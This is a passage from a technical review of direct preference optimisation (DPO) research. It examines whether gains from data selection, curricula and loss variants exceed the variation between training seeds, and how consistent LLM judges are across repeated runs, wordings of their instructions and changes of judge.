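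Chance is unlikely to explain the advantage of DRTS and DeltaUCB. Over five seeds, they gained an average of 11.4 and 10.1 points, each with a standard deviation of 0.6. Both gains are more than double the gain from random pairs. The headline scores are higher than these averages, so some of the reported lead may come from favourable runs.

Unsuitable DPO settings may account for more of the advantage of selected pairs over random ones. On UltraFeedback's original pairs, DPO raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 2.8 points, while SimPO raised it by 27.3 and IPO by 30.4. Changing the loss therefore helped about as much as the best selection rules did. Gorbatovski and colleagues found the three losses nearly level after tuning, which suggests that DPO was underperforming here despite a search for good settings. Selecting pairs with wide gaps between the answers may have compensated for this. With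 enough pairs, random selection did much better under SimPO and IPO than under DPO, but DRTS and DeltaUCB were still among the best rules with those losses and needed far fewer pairs.

### Filtering a fixed dataset

Most tests of filters come from researchers with a filter of their own to promote. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reported that nobody had systematically compared even the main public DPO datasets with training held fixed.

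In the available comparisons, the proposed selection methods tend to beat random subsets. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) ranks prompts by how much a model's preferences vary across pairs of answers, and trains on the top half, the bottom half or a random half. The top half gave the best models, including in a repeat with a different β, and the random half produced a training margin between the other two. Including a random half makes it possible to tell whether the top prompts help or the bottom ones only do harm.

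Papers also report success with filters based on opposite ideas. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) keeps pairs with a small implicit margin, which BeeS and Selective DPO tend to discard. It reports beating other selection methods, including Selective DPO, with the same amount of data, and beating the full dataset in 88% of cases. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* also argues for keeping the difficult pairs, and cites research in which removing them hurt performance on tests of trustworthiness. These results could all be correct for their own models and datasets. But because rules that pick opposite pairs each win in their inventors' experiments, a neutral comparison with random subsets would be more useful than another favourable result.

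A comparison of selected and random subsets should cover several sizes, because any advantage must disappear as the subset approaches the full dataset. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) found the clearest advantage for its method at small sizes. As the subsets grew, rival methods caught up with or overtook it on one measure.

For supervised fine-tuning, *Rethinking Data Selection* (2026) compared five difficulty-based selection rules with random samples of the same size. Random samples were competitive throughout and often best, and half the data was usually enough to match the full dataset. The paper's explanation is that a random sample keeps the variety of the original data, while a difficulty rule can discard whole types of example. The same could happen with preference pairs, although filtering them could also help by removing pairs in which the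 worse response is labelled as preferred.

### Shuffled order as a test of curricula

In *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*, Li, Geng and colleagues (2025) ran the best random control for a DPO curriculum. They sorted pairs into a nine-cell grid by prompt complexity and by the gap in quality between the two answers. Training moved from simple prompts with clear preferences to complex prompts with unclear ones. The control used the same nine stages and the same rule for updating the reference model, but assigned pairs to stages at random.

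The table gives averages over five seeds, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Order of pairs | UltraFeedback, Llama-3-8B: AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | OpenAssistant, Qwen2.5-7B: AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 28.6% (0.8) | 35.2% (1.0) | 24.2% (0.7) | 30.5% (0.9) |
| Random stages | 27.8% (0.9) | 34.5% (1.1) | 23.2% (0.9) | 29.5% (1.0) |
| By prompt complexity | 29.3% (0.9) | 35.9% (1.0) | 24.8% (0.9) | 30.8% (1.0) |
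| By gap between answers | 32.1% (0.7) | 38.5% (0.9) | 27.5% (0.7) | 33.2% (0.9) |
| By both, fixed path | 35.1% (0.7) | 41.2% (0.8) | 29.9% (0.7) | 35.8% (0.8) |
| By both, self-paced | 35.6% (0.6) | 41.8% (0.7) | 30.8% (0.6) | 36.5% (0.7) |

Random stages did slightly worse than standard DPO, so splitting training into stages did not produce the gain. On UltraFeedback, the fixed path beat random stages by 7.3 points on AlpacaEval 2, with a 95% interval of about 6.1 to 8.5 based on the variation between seeds. Sorting by the gap alone beat random stages by 4.3 points. That ordering came from Curriculum-DPO, an earlier method that Li and colleagues wanted to outperform, so they had no reason to favor it. This comparison is the closest to an independent test of a DPO curriculum, and it supports ordering the data.

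It is less clear what the ordering does. Li and colleagues say that when two answers are similar in quality, a pair's weight in the DPO update swings between 0 and 1, but a small implicit margin keeps that weight close to 0.5. The learning-rate schedule may be a simpler explanation. The rate rises over the first 10% of training and then follows a cosine curve down to zero. If one such schedule covers the whole run, the hardest ninth of the pairs, which come last, get about 1% of the peak rate on average. The curriculum would then be close to discarding those pairs. Running it in reverse, or with a constant learning rate, would separate the effect of the ordering from that of the schedule.

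This would also fit Gao and colleagues' finding that sorting made little difference once they removed the hard pairs. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) used a similar design for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It took the data that a curriculum used up to its best checkpoint, shuffled them and trained again. The shuffled data beat a fully random baseline but did worse than the ordered data, so both selection and order helped in that setting.

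Results from other kinds of training are mixed. In *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning to serve users with different preferences, shuffling the sequence of intermediate targets made every result worse. In *Similarity-Guided Curriculum Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Neural Architecture Synthesis* (2026), random order usually reached the same peak as the curriculum but varied more between epochs, and one epoch produced no working models.

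A curriculum also needs to be compared with more than one shuffled run, because shuffling adds noise. *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise* (Sweeney, 2026) traces this noise to optimisers such as AdamW, which keep a running average of past gradients, so an example's effect can depend on where it appears in training. In tests of supervised fine-tuning with 25 shuffles per recipe, a comparison based on one shuffle got the sign of a small difference wrong between 16.5% and 43.7% of the time, depending on the learning rate.

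Sweeney's formula for the number of runs each recipe needs, for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $\Delta$ at the usual 5% level, is

$$n\gtrsim15.7\left(\frac{\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation that comes from order. If Li and colleagues' spread between seeds stands in for $\sigma$, one or two runs per recipe would meet this formula for a 7.3-point difference. Their self-paced version leads the fixed path by only 0.5 points on UltraFeedback, and detecting a difference that small would take about 27 runs of each, where they had five.

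## Is the gain larger than the difference between training seeds?

Changing only the training seed can noticeably change the model that a recipe produces. Li trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with plain DPO under two seeds. One run solved 16.5% of the GSM8K test problems and the other 12.4%. If one of those runs had included a tweak that had no effect, a paper could have reported a 4-point gain or loss from it. To show that a tweak helped, researchers need to compare its gain with the spread between runs of the unchanged recipe.

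### Training seeds and answer seeds

Papers use "seed" for two different things. Changing the training seed produces a different model, while changing the answer seed affects only the random sampling when a trained model generates its answers.

Suppose scores vary between training runs with a standard deviation of $\sigma_T$, and between sets of answers from one model with a standard deviation of $\sigma_A$. An average over $k$ training runs, with $m$ sets of answers from each, has the variance

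$$\frac{\sigma_T^2}{k}+\frac{\sigma_A^2}{km}$$

With one training run, extra sets of answers shrink only the second term. If $\sigma_T$ is 2 points and $\sigma_A$ is 0.9, the average of five sets of answers from one model has a true standard deviation of 2.04 points, but a standard error calculated from those five sets would be only 0.40. Five training runs with one set of answers each would reduce the true standard deviation of the average to 0.98.

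*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho et al., 2026) proposes a DPO variant called RePO and reports mathematics scores "across five random seeds". These seeds change only how the finished models sample answers, and the paper mentions no retraining. For Qwen3-1.7B, RePO averages 79.3% on GSM8K and DPO averages 76.1%, each with a standard deviation of 0.9 points. The 95% interval for the difference is about 2.0 to 4.5 points. This is good evidence that this one RePO model beats this one DPO model, but retraining either could change the result.

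Kim and colleagues correctly say their intervals cover variation from sampling answers, but a reader who sees only "five random seeds" could easily think the intervals also cover differences between training runs. Sampling answers with more seeds also wouldn't correct for unequal tuning. In the mathematics experiments, the team searched settings only for its own methods and trained them at ten times the baselines' learning rate.

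The five seeds don't cover every way of producing answers. On Qwen3-4B, a baseline called RPO scored 90.3% on GSM8K when it always chose the most probable token, 2.4 points above DPO. With random sampling, it averaged 79.4%, 8.3 points below DPO. The standard deviations between answer seeds were below 1 point for both methods, so they didn't reveal this reversal.

RePO's AlpacaEval 2 result has no seed spread of either kind. For Qwen3-1.7B, the length-controlled win rate was 36.6%, compared with 23.9% for DPO.

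### Nineteen variants against plain DPO

Li compared plain DPO with 19 variants by training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model five times with each recipe, for 100 runs in total. The variants used their published default settings. Li scored each run by its accuracy on GSM8K, which needs no judge.

Testing 19 variants at the usual 5% level should produce about one false alarm even if none of them differs from DPO. Li therefore applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, giving a threshold of 0.26% for each.

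The table groups the variants as Li does and gives each one's difference from plain DPO in points, with the standard deviation between seeds in brackets. Plain DPO averaged 49.8%, with a standard deviation of 2.3.

| Family | Difference from plain DPO |
|---|---|
| Weighting and calibration | DPOP +3.9 (1.8), CalDPO +2.4 (1.6), FocalPO −2.7 (3.3), BetaDPO −4.0 (4.3) |
| No reference model | ORPO +4.1 (0.6), CPO +1.7 (1.6), AlphaPO −8.1 (5.1), SimPO −11.5 (2.1) |
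| Alternative divergence | IPO +2.6 (0.8), GPO +1.2 (2.4), Hinge +0.1 (2.4), RDPO −3.0 (2.5) |
| Data augmentation | SPPO +2.8 (1.5), ODPO −1.4 (3.2), APO −1.7 (2.7), EXO −2.2 (2.9) |
| Robustness | RobustDPO +1.1 (2.1), CDPO +1.0 (1.9) |
| Unpaired answers | KTO +0.7 (2.1) |

No family of variants is uniformly better or worse than DPO. The four weighting variants average almost exactly the same score as DPO, but the best scores nearly 8 points higher than the worst. BetaDPO, which adapts β during training, had the second-largest spread between seeds of any recipe, and Li describes its training as extremely unstable. CalDPO's final loss ranged from 10 to 45, but its average accuracy was higher than plain DPO's.

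ORPO's 4.1-point lead has a p-value of 0.013, which passes an ordinary 5% test but fails the corrected one. DPOP, with a p-value of 0.019, also fails the corrected test. The 95% interval for ORPO's gain is about 1.3 to 6.9 points without the correction and roughly −2 to 10 with it, so the corrected interval includes both no gain and a very large one.

SimPO is the only variant that differs significantly from DPO, and it performs worse. Differences between seeds are too small to explain the gap, but SimPO's settings may again have hurt its performance.

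Li concludes that "the upside is noise, the downside is real" and recommends plain DPO. Plain DPO is a reasonable default, but the claim that the upside is noise needs a test that could have detected a gain.

### What five seeds could have detected

The power of a test is its chance of detecting a difference that really exists. Li states that five seeds give 80% power for differences of 1 point or more. The spreads in the table don't support that. For two recipes with $n$ runs each, the smallest difference that a test detects 80% of the time is

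$$\Delta=\delta\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between seeds and $\delta$ depends on the threshold and the number of runs. With five runs per recipe and the corrected threshold, $\delta$ is about 5.4. If both recipes have DPO's spread of 2.3, the smallest reliably detectable difference is about 7.8 points. Without the correction, $\delta$ falls to 3.2 and the detectable difference to 4.7 points.

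A true gain of 1 point would pass the corrected test less than 1% of the time. Even a true gain of 4.1 points, the size of ORPO's measured lead, would pass less than 20% of the time.

The error seems to come from how the paper converts points to standard deviations. It treats 1 point as 0.8 standard deviations, which implies a standard deviation of 1.25 points, but DPO's was nearly twice that. Even without the correction, five runs per recipe would detect a difference of 0.8 standard deviations only about 20% of the time.

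AlphaPO scored 8.1 points below DPO, but its runs varied so much that the difference was not significant. Because the test could not detect a loss this large, it can't rule out a 1-point gain.

Some of the losses probably do perform differently at their default settings. Without SimPO and AlphaPO, the averages of the other 18 recipes, including plain DPO, have a standard deviation of 2.4 points. If all 18 had the same true accuracy, variation between seeds would produce a standard deviation of only about 1.1 points. However, five runs are too few to identify which losses beat DPO.

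All of these calculations assume that the reported spreads measure real differences between training runs, and there is reason to doubt that.

### When different seeds give the same run

Li's code used PyTorch's DistributedSampler, which shuffles the training examples and divides them among the GPUs. DistributedSampler has its own seed, which defaults to 0, and the code never passed the training seed to it, so every run used the data in the same order. The starting weights were also fixed and the calculations were deterministic, so changing the training seed usually had no effect.

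Plain DPO on the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored exactly 51.18% under all three seeds in the main comparison because Li had run the same experiment three times. The standard deviation of zero therefore doesn't show that the result is stable across seeds.

After fixing the fault, Li retrained five methods on that model with three seeds each. Plain DPO scored 49.6%, 49.4% and 48.2%, all below the original figure. SimPO's average fell from 43.4% to 38.7%. The averages for SFT, IPO and KTO also fell, by less than a point. The default order may have happened to suit all five methods, in which case repeating the faulty runs could not have revealed it.

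It is unclear how much the fault affected the 100 runs with DPO variants. Li reports that 12 of the 20 recipes ended with byte-identical losses across all five seeds, and attributes this to the sampler. Identical losses suggest identical models, which should give identical answers when they always pick the most probable token. Yet all 20 recipes show a spread in accuracy of at least 0.6 points. Li doesn't explain the spread or report rerunning the 100 runs with the fault fixed.

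For plain DPO, the corrected runs give a standard deviation of 0.75 points, about a third of the figure from the 100 runs. (The paper reports 0.61 because it divides by the number of runs instead of the usual one fewer.) If 0.75 is right, five seeds would be enough to reliably detect a difference of about 2.6 points at the corrected threshold, or 1.5 without the correction, both still more than 1 point. But a standard deviation estimated from only three runs is very uncertain. Its 95% interval is about 0.4 to 4.7 points, which doesn't rule out the larger figure.

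One variant, IPO, beat DPO under all three seeds in the corrected runs, by 3.0, 2.7 and 3.8 points. The 95% interval for the average difference is about 1.8 to 4.5 points. IPO also led by 2.6 points in the 100-run comparison. Its gain therefore holds across these training seeds, at least for this model, these settings and this test.

It may not extend much further, since IPO trailed DPO by 2.5 points in Li's single runs at 7 billion parameters. Li did not retrain ORPO or DPOP, the two variants with the largest leads.

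Li suspects that the same fault affects other studies that train on several GPUs, but doesn't say how many. Researchers can easily check for it by comparing the final losses of runs with different seeds. If the losses match to the last digit, the runs are probably copies.

### A large step that is stable across seeds

The difference between an SFT model and a DPO model can be much larger than the variation between seeds. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) trained a model to reconstruct a text from the internal activations that the text produced in a language model. A second model answered questions using only the reconstruction, and a judge scored the answers from 0 to 1.

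The team compared SFT with DPO under five training seeds and calculated the gain for each seed. DPO raised the score on questions about general meaning by an average of 0.089 (95% interval about 0.077 to 0.101), with a standard deviation of 0.010 between seeds. On questions about details, the average gain was 0.070 (95% interval about 0.059 to 0.081), with a standard deviation of 0.009.

Gains eight or nine times the spread between seeds are very unlikely to disappear with a different set of seeds. However, the same Qwen model judged the answers and supplied the scores used to build the preference pairs, so part of the gain may be specific to that judge, and running more seeds would not remove that part. The task is also very different from ordinary chat.

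The same experiments tested smaller changes to the recipe, including adding a reward for recovering names and numbers to the rule that selects preference pairs. With this reward, the score for general meaning was 0.7 points lower and the score for details was 1.4 points lower. The DPO gain varied by about 1 point between seeds, so a single comparison can't establish differences this small between selection rules, although five seeds are plenty to establish the gain from SFT to DPO.

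### Seed differences inside a total score

Two training runs can get the same total score with different answers. In *CaveBench* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a model looks at images from inside a physical apparatus and has to work out which outside controls someone operated. Each question covers one to six events, and an answer counts only if it gets every event right.

The team fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on the task and then applied DPO, SimPO or KTO. The paper gives separate results for two seeds each of SimPO and KTO but only one set of scores for DPO.

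| Training run | Three events | Four events | Five events | Six events | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 69.0% | 52.5% | 29.0% | 30.5% | 56.5% |
| SimPO, first seed | 65.0% | 57.0% | 32.0% | 31.5% | 57.2% |
| SimPO, second seed | 66.5% | 55.0% | 33.0% | 32.0% | 57.2% |
| KTO, first seed | 67.0% | 35.0% | 12.5% | 14.5% | 47.8% |
| KTO, second seed | 69.0% | 41.5% | 19.0% | 14.5% | 50.3% |

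The percentages imply that both SimPO runs answered 675 of the 1,180 questions correctly. The second run did worse on questions with one and four events and better on those with three, five and six, and the differences cancelled out. Estimating seed variation from these two totals would therefore give zero, which could make SimPO's 0.7-point lead over DPO seem reliable. The two KTO runs differ by 2.5 points overall and by 6.5 points on the four-event questions.

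Averaging over many questions reduces some kinds of noise, so a total can be more stable than its parts. But two matching totals are weak evidence that the total is more stable. A claim of a gain in one category of prompts also needs the spread between seeds for that category, because the spread for the total may be much smaller.

### How many runs does a 1-point gain need?

GSM8K accuracy and win rates may vary between seeds by different amounts, so the most useful estimates of seed variation come from AlpacaEval itself. Some of the best are from the nine-stage curriculum experiments described earlier, which used five seeds per recipe. The standard deviation on AlpacaEval 2 was between 0.6 and 0.9 points for all six recipes on both datasets, so 0.8 is a reasonable working figure for a stable DPO run on a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters. It may include some noise from the judge as well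 as differences between the trained models.

In the online DPO runs by Oh and colleagues, the standard deviation of the win rate ranged from 0.1 points to more than 30, so a researcher can't assume it will be 0.8 for a new recipe without checking.

If the standard deviation is 0.8, two single runs of the same recipe will differ by up to 2.2 points 95% of the time. Many gains reported from one run are no larger than that. BeeS's 0.2-point gain on Qwen-2.5-14B is much smaller, while RainbowPO's 8.0-point lead over tuned DPO is much larger. If the standard deviation is 2.3, the range widens to 6.4 points, and only the largest reported gains exceed it. Picking the best of many runs makes a false gain even more likely.

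The next table gives the approximate number of training runs each recipe needs. The numbers come from Sweeney's formula in the previous section, adjusted slightly because the spread is estimated from few runs.

| True gain | Runs per recipe, standard deviation 0.8 | Runs per recipe, standard deviation 2.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 12 | 84 |
| 2 points | 4 | 22 |
| 3 points | 3 | 11 |
| 5 points | 2 | 5 |

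Doing this is affordable for small models. Li's DPO runs on a 1.5-billion-parameter model took about 20 minutes each on one H100 GPU. Training two recipes 84 times each would take 56 GPU-hours and cost about $170 at the $3 an hour that Li assumes. Mahadik and colleagues' runs on UltraFeedback with an 8-billion-parameter model averaged about 19 GPU-hours each. Twelve runs of each recipe would take about 450 GPU-hours and cost about $1,350 at the same price, not including judging.

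Researchers can sometimes use fewer runs by pairing the seeds, so that the tweak and the baseline see the data in the same order and any random variation they share cancels out. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the paired gain had a standard deviation of about 1 point, so ten pairs of runs would be enough to detect a 1-point gain. Pairing works well for testing a new loss, which can use the same data in the same order as plain DPO. It helps less with data selection, because the two recipes train on different preference pairs and can't share a complete order.

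## Does the same judge give the same verdict twice?

A model's win rate can change without retraining, because the judge may change some of its verdicts when it is rerun on the same answers. Researchers usually try to prevent this by fixing the judge's version and setting its temperature, which controls how randomly it picks each token, to zero. At zero, the judge always picks the most probable next token, so the same input should always produce the same verdict, but on commercial services it often doesn't.

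### Why temperature zero is not enough

Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the total. On a calculator that keeps three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010. A language model does a huge number of sums like this for every token.

Rounding makes a judge's calculations differ between runs only if the order of addition changes. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and that the software may split its sums differently when the batch size changes. A judge's calculations can therefore depend on how busy the server is. A difference in the last digit can change the judge's choice of token only when two tokens are almost equally probable, but one changed word can alter the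 rest of its written reasoning and its verdict.

Rane (2026), in *Exact on Paper*, tested an open model with 4 billion parameters on 3,380 questions at temperature zero. Sending the same questions in a different order changed the text of 29% of the answers and switched 1.72% of them between correct and incorrect, but total accuracy moved by only about 0.2 points. Changes were most common where the model's two most likely tokens were almost equally likely, and on long mathematical derivations. Using software that adds numbers in the same order regardless of the batch made every answer identical and slowed generation by about 4%.

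That model was answering questions, not judging, and Rane controlled the server. The same cause is likely for commercial judges, but outsiders can't confirm it. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, lists two other possible causes. Some models send each token through only part of the network, and the other requests in the batch may influence which part. Providers may also spread requests over different kinds of hardware. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) cites experiments in which the type of GPU changed a model's answers at temperature zero, though again the model was not acting as a judge.

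### Ten identical runs

Ayyagari generated one set of answers from ten models and had four judges each assess the full set ten times at temperature zero. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the main judge, and the other three were Claude models. The judges picked a winner or declared a tie on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, and gave the benchmark's usual grades on MT-Bench.

The flip rate is the chance that two identical runs of a judge give different verdicts on the same comparison. If a judge prefers one answer in $a$ of $R$ runs and the other answer in the rest, the flip rate for that comparison is

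$$\frac{a(R-a)}{R(R-1)/2}$$

If the verdicts split 7–3 over ten runs, they differ in 7 × 3 = 21 of the 45 possible pairs of runs, so the flip rate is 47%. A 9–1 split gives 20%, and a unanimous result gives zero. Ayyagari averages this figure over all comparisons and counts a change from a win to a tie as a flip. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, uses "flip rate" to mean the share of verdicts on the losing side, which would be 30% for the 7–3 split, so flip rates from different papers may not be comparable.

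| Judge | Flip rate, Arena-Hard | Flip rate, AlpacaEval 2 | Change of leader between two models, MT-Bench first turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% | 5.39% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 0.74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% | 12.15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | – | 14.71% |

On the two benchmarks with direct comparisons, the rates of changed verdicts range from 0.13% to 9.7%. These rates may be too low because Ayyagari did not stop the provider from returning stored verdicts to repeated requests. Stored verdicts could also explain part of Haiku's consistency.

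On Arena-Hard, Gemini gave the same verdict in all ten runs for 87.5% of comparisons. The remaining 12.5% had an average flip rate of about 40%. These flips barely affected Gemini's ranking of the models. The top model, top three and top five were the same in every run, and no model moved from beating the comparison model to losing to it.

This is reassuring for a leaderboard of ten models from several companies, but less so for a tweak and its baseline, whose scores are usually much closer. When the gap is small enough, even a low flip rate can change the winner. The most relevant pair in the experiment is two Llama models with AlpacaEval 2 win rates of 39.6% and 39.3%, which Gemini ranked in the opposite order in four of the ten runs. Haiku had almost no flips, but its top five on Arena-Hard still differed in at least 36% of pairs of runs, because two models were nearly tied at the cutoff.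 Sonnet 4.5's top three differed in at least 51%.

### An unchanged score with different outcomes underneath

In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) deliberately chose two closely matched models, GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini. GPT-4.1 compared their fixed answers to 500 prompts from the second version of Arena-Hard, judging each pair in both orders. Yorke averaged the two verdicts, so each prompt counted as a win for one model or a tie. The overall score runs from 0 to 100, with 50 meaning the two models are even.

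The experiment used eight sets of instructions, made from three choices:

- Arena-Hard's usual criteria, or criteria that put accuracy first
- written reasoning before the verdict, or the verdict alone
- no description of the task, or a sentence calling it coding assistance

All 17 runs took place on one day, with three runs of the default instructions and two of each alternative.

The three default runs scored 52.82, 54.02 and 53.50. On average, 21.2% of prompts changed outcome between any two of these runs, a share Yorke calls the test–retest disagreement. Most of the changes were into or out of a tie, and only about 2% of prompts switched from a win for one model to a win for the other. Prompts that had been exact ties in a separate run with the default instructions changed outcome 43.4% of the time on a repeat, compared with about 5% for prompts where the preference had been strong.

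This rate is about four times Gemini's in Ayyagari's experiment. Part of the difference comes from using two verdicts per prompt, since if each changed 5% of the time, at least one would change on nearly 10% of prompts. The closeness of the two models probably accounts for more. Yorke suspects that written reasoning matters most, because the runs without it had rates of only 2% to 7%. But Ayyagari's judges also wrote an explanation before each verdict, so reasoning can't explain the whole difference.

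### Changing the judge's instructions

The next table compares each alternative with the default instructions.

| Instructions | Change in score | Outcomes that differ from the default | Outcomes that change on an unchanged repeat | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | – | – | 21.2% | 18.5% |
| Coding description | +0.47 | 23.3% | 17.7% | 18.2% |
| Accuracy first | −0.49 | 26.9% | 19.3% | 21.1% |
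| Accuracy first, coding description | −0.35 | 28.2% | 19.3% | 19.3% |
| Verdict alone | −4.09 | 41.6% | 5.6% | 43.5% |
| Verdict alone, coding description | −3.52 | 37.7% | 7.0% | 41.0% |
| Verdict alone, accuracy first | −3.96 | 46.6% | 2.0% | 52.7% |
| All three changes | −3.71 | 44.3% | 3.4% | 50.6% |

Some outcomes would have changed even with the same instructions, so Yorke subtracts the average of the two repeat rates. For the verdict-alone instructions, this leaves 41.6 − (21.2 + 5.6)/2 = 28.2 percentage points. The accuracy-first criteria leave 6.7 points, although the score hardly changed. The coding description leaves 3.8 points, mostly from mathematics prompts, where the description was false.

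Asking the judge for its verdict alone lowered GPT-4.1 mini's score by 4.09 points, and most of the changed outcomes were new ties. If ties had replaced the same share of each model's wins, the score would have fallen only about 1 point towards 50, so they probably replaced a larger share of GPT-4.1 mini's wins than of o3-mini's. The verdict-only instructions also left out other steps, such as having the judge write its own answer first, so the missing explanation may not be the cause of the drop.

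The verdict-alone judge was also much steadier, but that doesn't necessarily make its verdicts better. Yorke had no human labels to compare them with, though a few prompts allowed a direct check. On one programming task, GPT-4.1 mini's code failed all three worked examples and o3-mini's passed all three. In an earlier run, the default instructions produced a decisive win for the failing code, while the accuracy-first instructions favoured the working code. A later repeat of the default instructions reversed the verdict. One case can't establish how often this happens, but it shows that changing the instructions or repeating the run can change whether the judge prefers the broken code.

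Rewording a judge's prompt may change its verdict even when the meaning stays the same. Yagubyan tested two equivalent prompts on ten questions with two small OpenAI judges, and took the majority of 20 verdicts for each prompt. The majority differed between the prompts in 5 of the 20 combinations of question and judge. The answers were close in quality, so some of those majorities might also have changed if the same prompt had been run again.

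### When errors cancel and when they don't

Suppose 25 of 500 verdicts (5%) change between two runs, each from a full win to a full loss or the reverse. If each is equally likely to move either way, independently of the others, the score typically shifts by about $\sqrt{25}=5$ prompts, or 1 point. If all 25 moved the same way, it would shift by 5 points. In Yorke's first two default runs, 105 prompts changed outcome, 56 towards GPT-4.1 mini and 49 towards o3-mini, so most of the movement cancelled.

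The remaining difference was still 1.2 points, as large as many gains that researchers have credited to a tweak. For example, DiscoPOP's lead over plain DPO was 0.6 points when each was compared with the SFT model, and RainbowPO's change to the learning-rate warm-up added 1.0. Repeating the judge's run helps put such gains in context because it compares a model with itself, so the true gain is zero.

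The 95% interval for that 1.2-point difference runs from 0.05 to 2.39. If one run had used a tweak and the other its baseline, the difference would have passed the usual test for a real gain. The other two pairs of default runs gave intervals that include zero. One false alarm in three comparisons has about a 12% chance, so it isn't very surprising. An interval built from prompt-by-prompt differences already allows for random changes in verdicts, but a win rate reported without an interval doesn't.

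Yorke also applied Arena-Hard's own scoring to the three unchanged runs, and GPT-4.1 mini came 11th, 7th and 11th among 28 models. Its rank changed because several neighbouring models were within about 2 points of it. So a paper could report a rise of four places that came from running the judge again.

AlpacaEval's standard judge may be steadier than this. It scores each prompt as a probability, so a tiny numerical difference should shift the result slightly instead of turning a win into a loss. Neither Ayyagari nor Yorke tested that format, and the 1-point figure comes from a different benchmark with fewer prompts, so it may not hold for every AlpacaEval result.

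Running a judge repeatedly doesn't cancel errors that lean in one direction. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) measured how well 17 judges agreed with themselves at temperature zero, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent on MT-Bench, at 0.992, yet it chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time. Showing each pair in both orders helps with this position bias, but repeating the same order doesn't. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found the same problem in essay scoring, where judges gave consistent scores that were wrong in a direction particular to each judge, and it notes that repeating the scoring makes a biased estimate more precise.

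Grading several items in one prompt can also cause a lasting shift in a judge's verdicts. In *Judged in Company* (2026), models graded items this way to reduce the number of model calls, and regrouping the items changed 10% to 15% of decisions. A majority vote over fifteen groupings did not restore the verdicts the same models gave when they graded each item alone.

### When the same judge labels the training pairs

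An average over 500 prompts can hide unstable verdicts, but a preference dataset uses each verdict separately. If a researcher turned Yorke's default verdicts into training pairs and dropped the ties, about 19% of the prompts would appear in one run's dataset but not the other's, and about 2% would appear in both with opposite labels. Verdicts on a typical training set would probably change less between runs, since the two responses in a pair often differ more in quality than these two models' responses do.

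Random label errors mostly weaken the preference that DPO learns, as Deng and colleagues' argument about shrinkage implies. Repeating the judgment changes few strong verdicts, which gives some support to their practice of keeping only pairs with a large margin. Majority voting is another remedy, but it takes more computation. With the judges at a temperature of 1, Yagubyan needed an average of 11 verdicts per question to match the majority of 50 with 95% probability, and on the hardest questions even 50 were not enough.

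Consistent bias in a judge does more damage than inconsistent verdicts. When the same judge labels the training pairs and scores the test, a model that learns the judge's mistakes can appear to improve, as in Oh and colleagues' run that ended in empty answers. Yorke's untested hypothesis is that when both answers in a pair are correct, the label may train the model on presentation instead of quality.

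Comparing a tweak with plain DPO removes some of this problem, because both models learn from the same labels. But a filter that keeps the pairs the judge scored with the largest margins will concentrate the judge's preferences, including its mistakes, and the same judge will probably score the filtered model higher as a result. Repeated runs can't distinguish this effect from a real improvement, but scoring with a judge that wasn't used for labelling might.

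### What better reporting would cost

Ayyagari proposes running the judge at least five times for any published score, using judges from at least two families and making sure that no run reuses stored verdicts. Researchers would publish the scores from each run and report how many comparisons ever changed verdict and how often those did. They would also resample prompts and runs together to estimate the probability that the new method beats its actual competitor. Five runs are enough to steady an average but give little information about any single prompt. An answer that loses all five times could still have up to about a 45% chance of winning.

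Yorke's proposal focuses more on the instructions. Researchers would choose a few reasonable alternatives in advance, run each twice, and report how much the score and the individual outcomes changed, both between sets of instructions and between identical runs. Each set of instructions needs its own repeat, because the rate at which outcomes changed between identical runs ranged from 2.0% to 21.2% in the experiment.

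Neither plan is expensive for a single comparison. Ayyagari's full experiment cost about $5,000 and produced roughly half a million verdicts, so each verdict cost about one cent. At that price, judging a tweak and its baseline five times on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts would cost about $80. Testing both models on Arena-Hard's 500 prompts under three sets of instructions, with two runs of each and both answer orders, would take 12,000 calls and cost about $120. Prices vary a good deal between judges, and repetition adds more expense when a researcher is scoring dozens of settings during tuning. Repeating only the final comparison would avoid most of that expense.

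The three default scores in Yorke's experiment have a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, and averaging five judging runs would reduce that to about 0.3. But extra judging wouldn't reduce the differences between training seeds, which are around 0.8 points for a stable recipe, so after a few repeats the money is better spent on training the model again.

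## Does another judge, or a person, name the same winner?

Rerunning the same judge doesn't remove its biases. If it scores answers with numbered lists higher, a tweak that teaches a model to write more of them will show a gain every time. Researchers can check for this by giving the same answers to a different judge or to people. The published comparisons seem to conflict. In one, two judges ranked a set of models almost identically. In another, changing the judge altered more than a third of the outcomes.

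### Two judges on nine DPO settings

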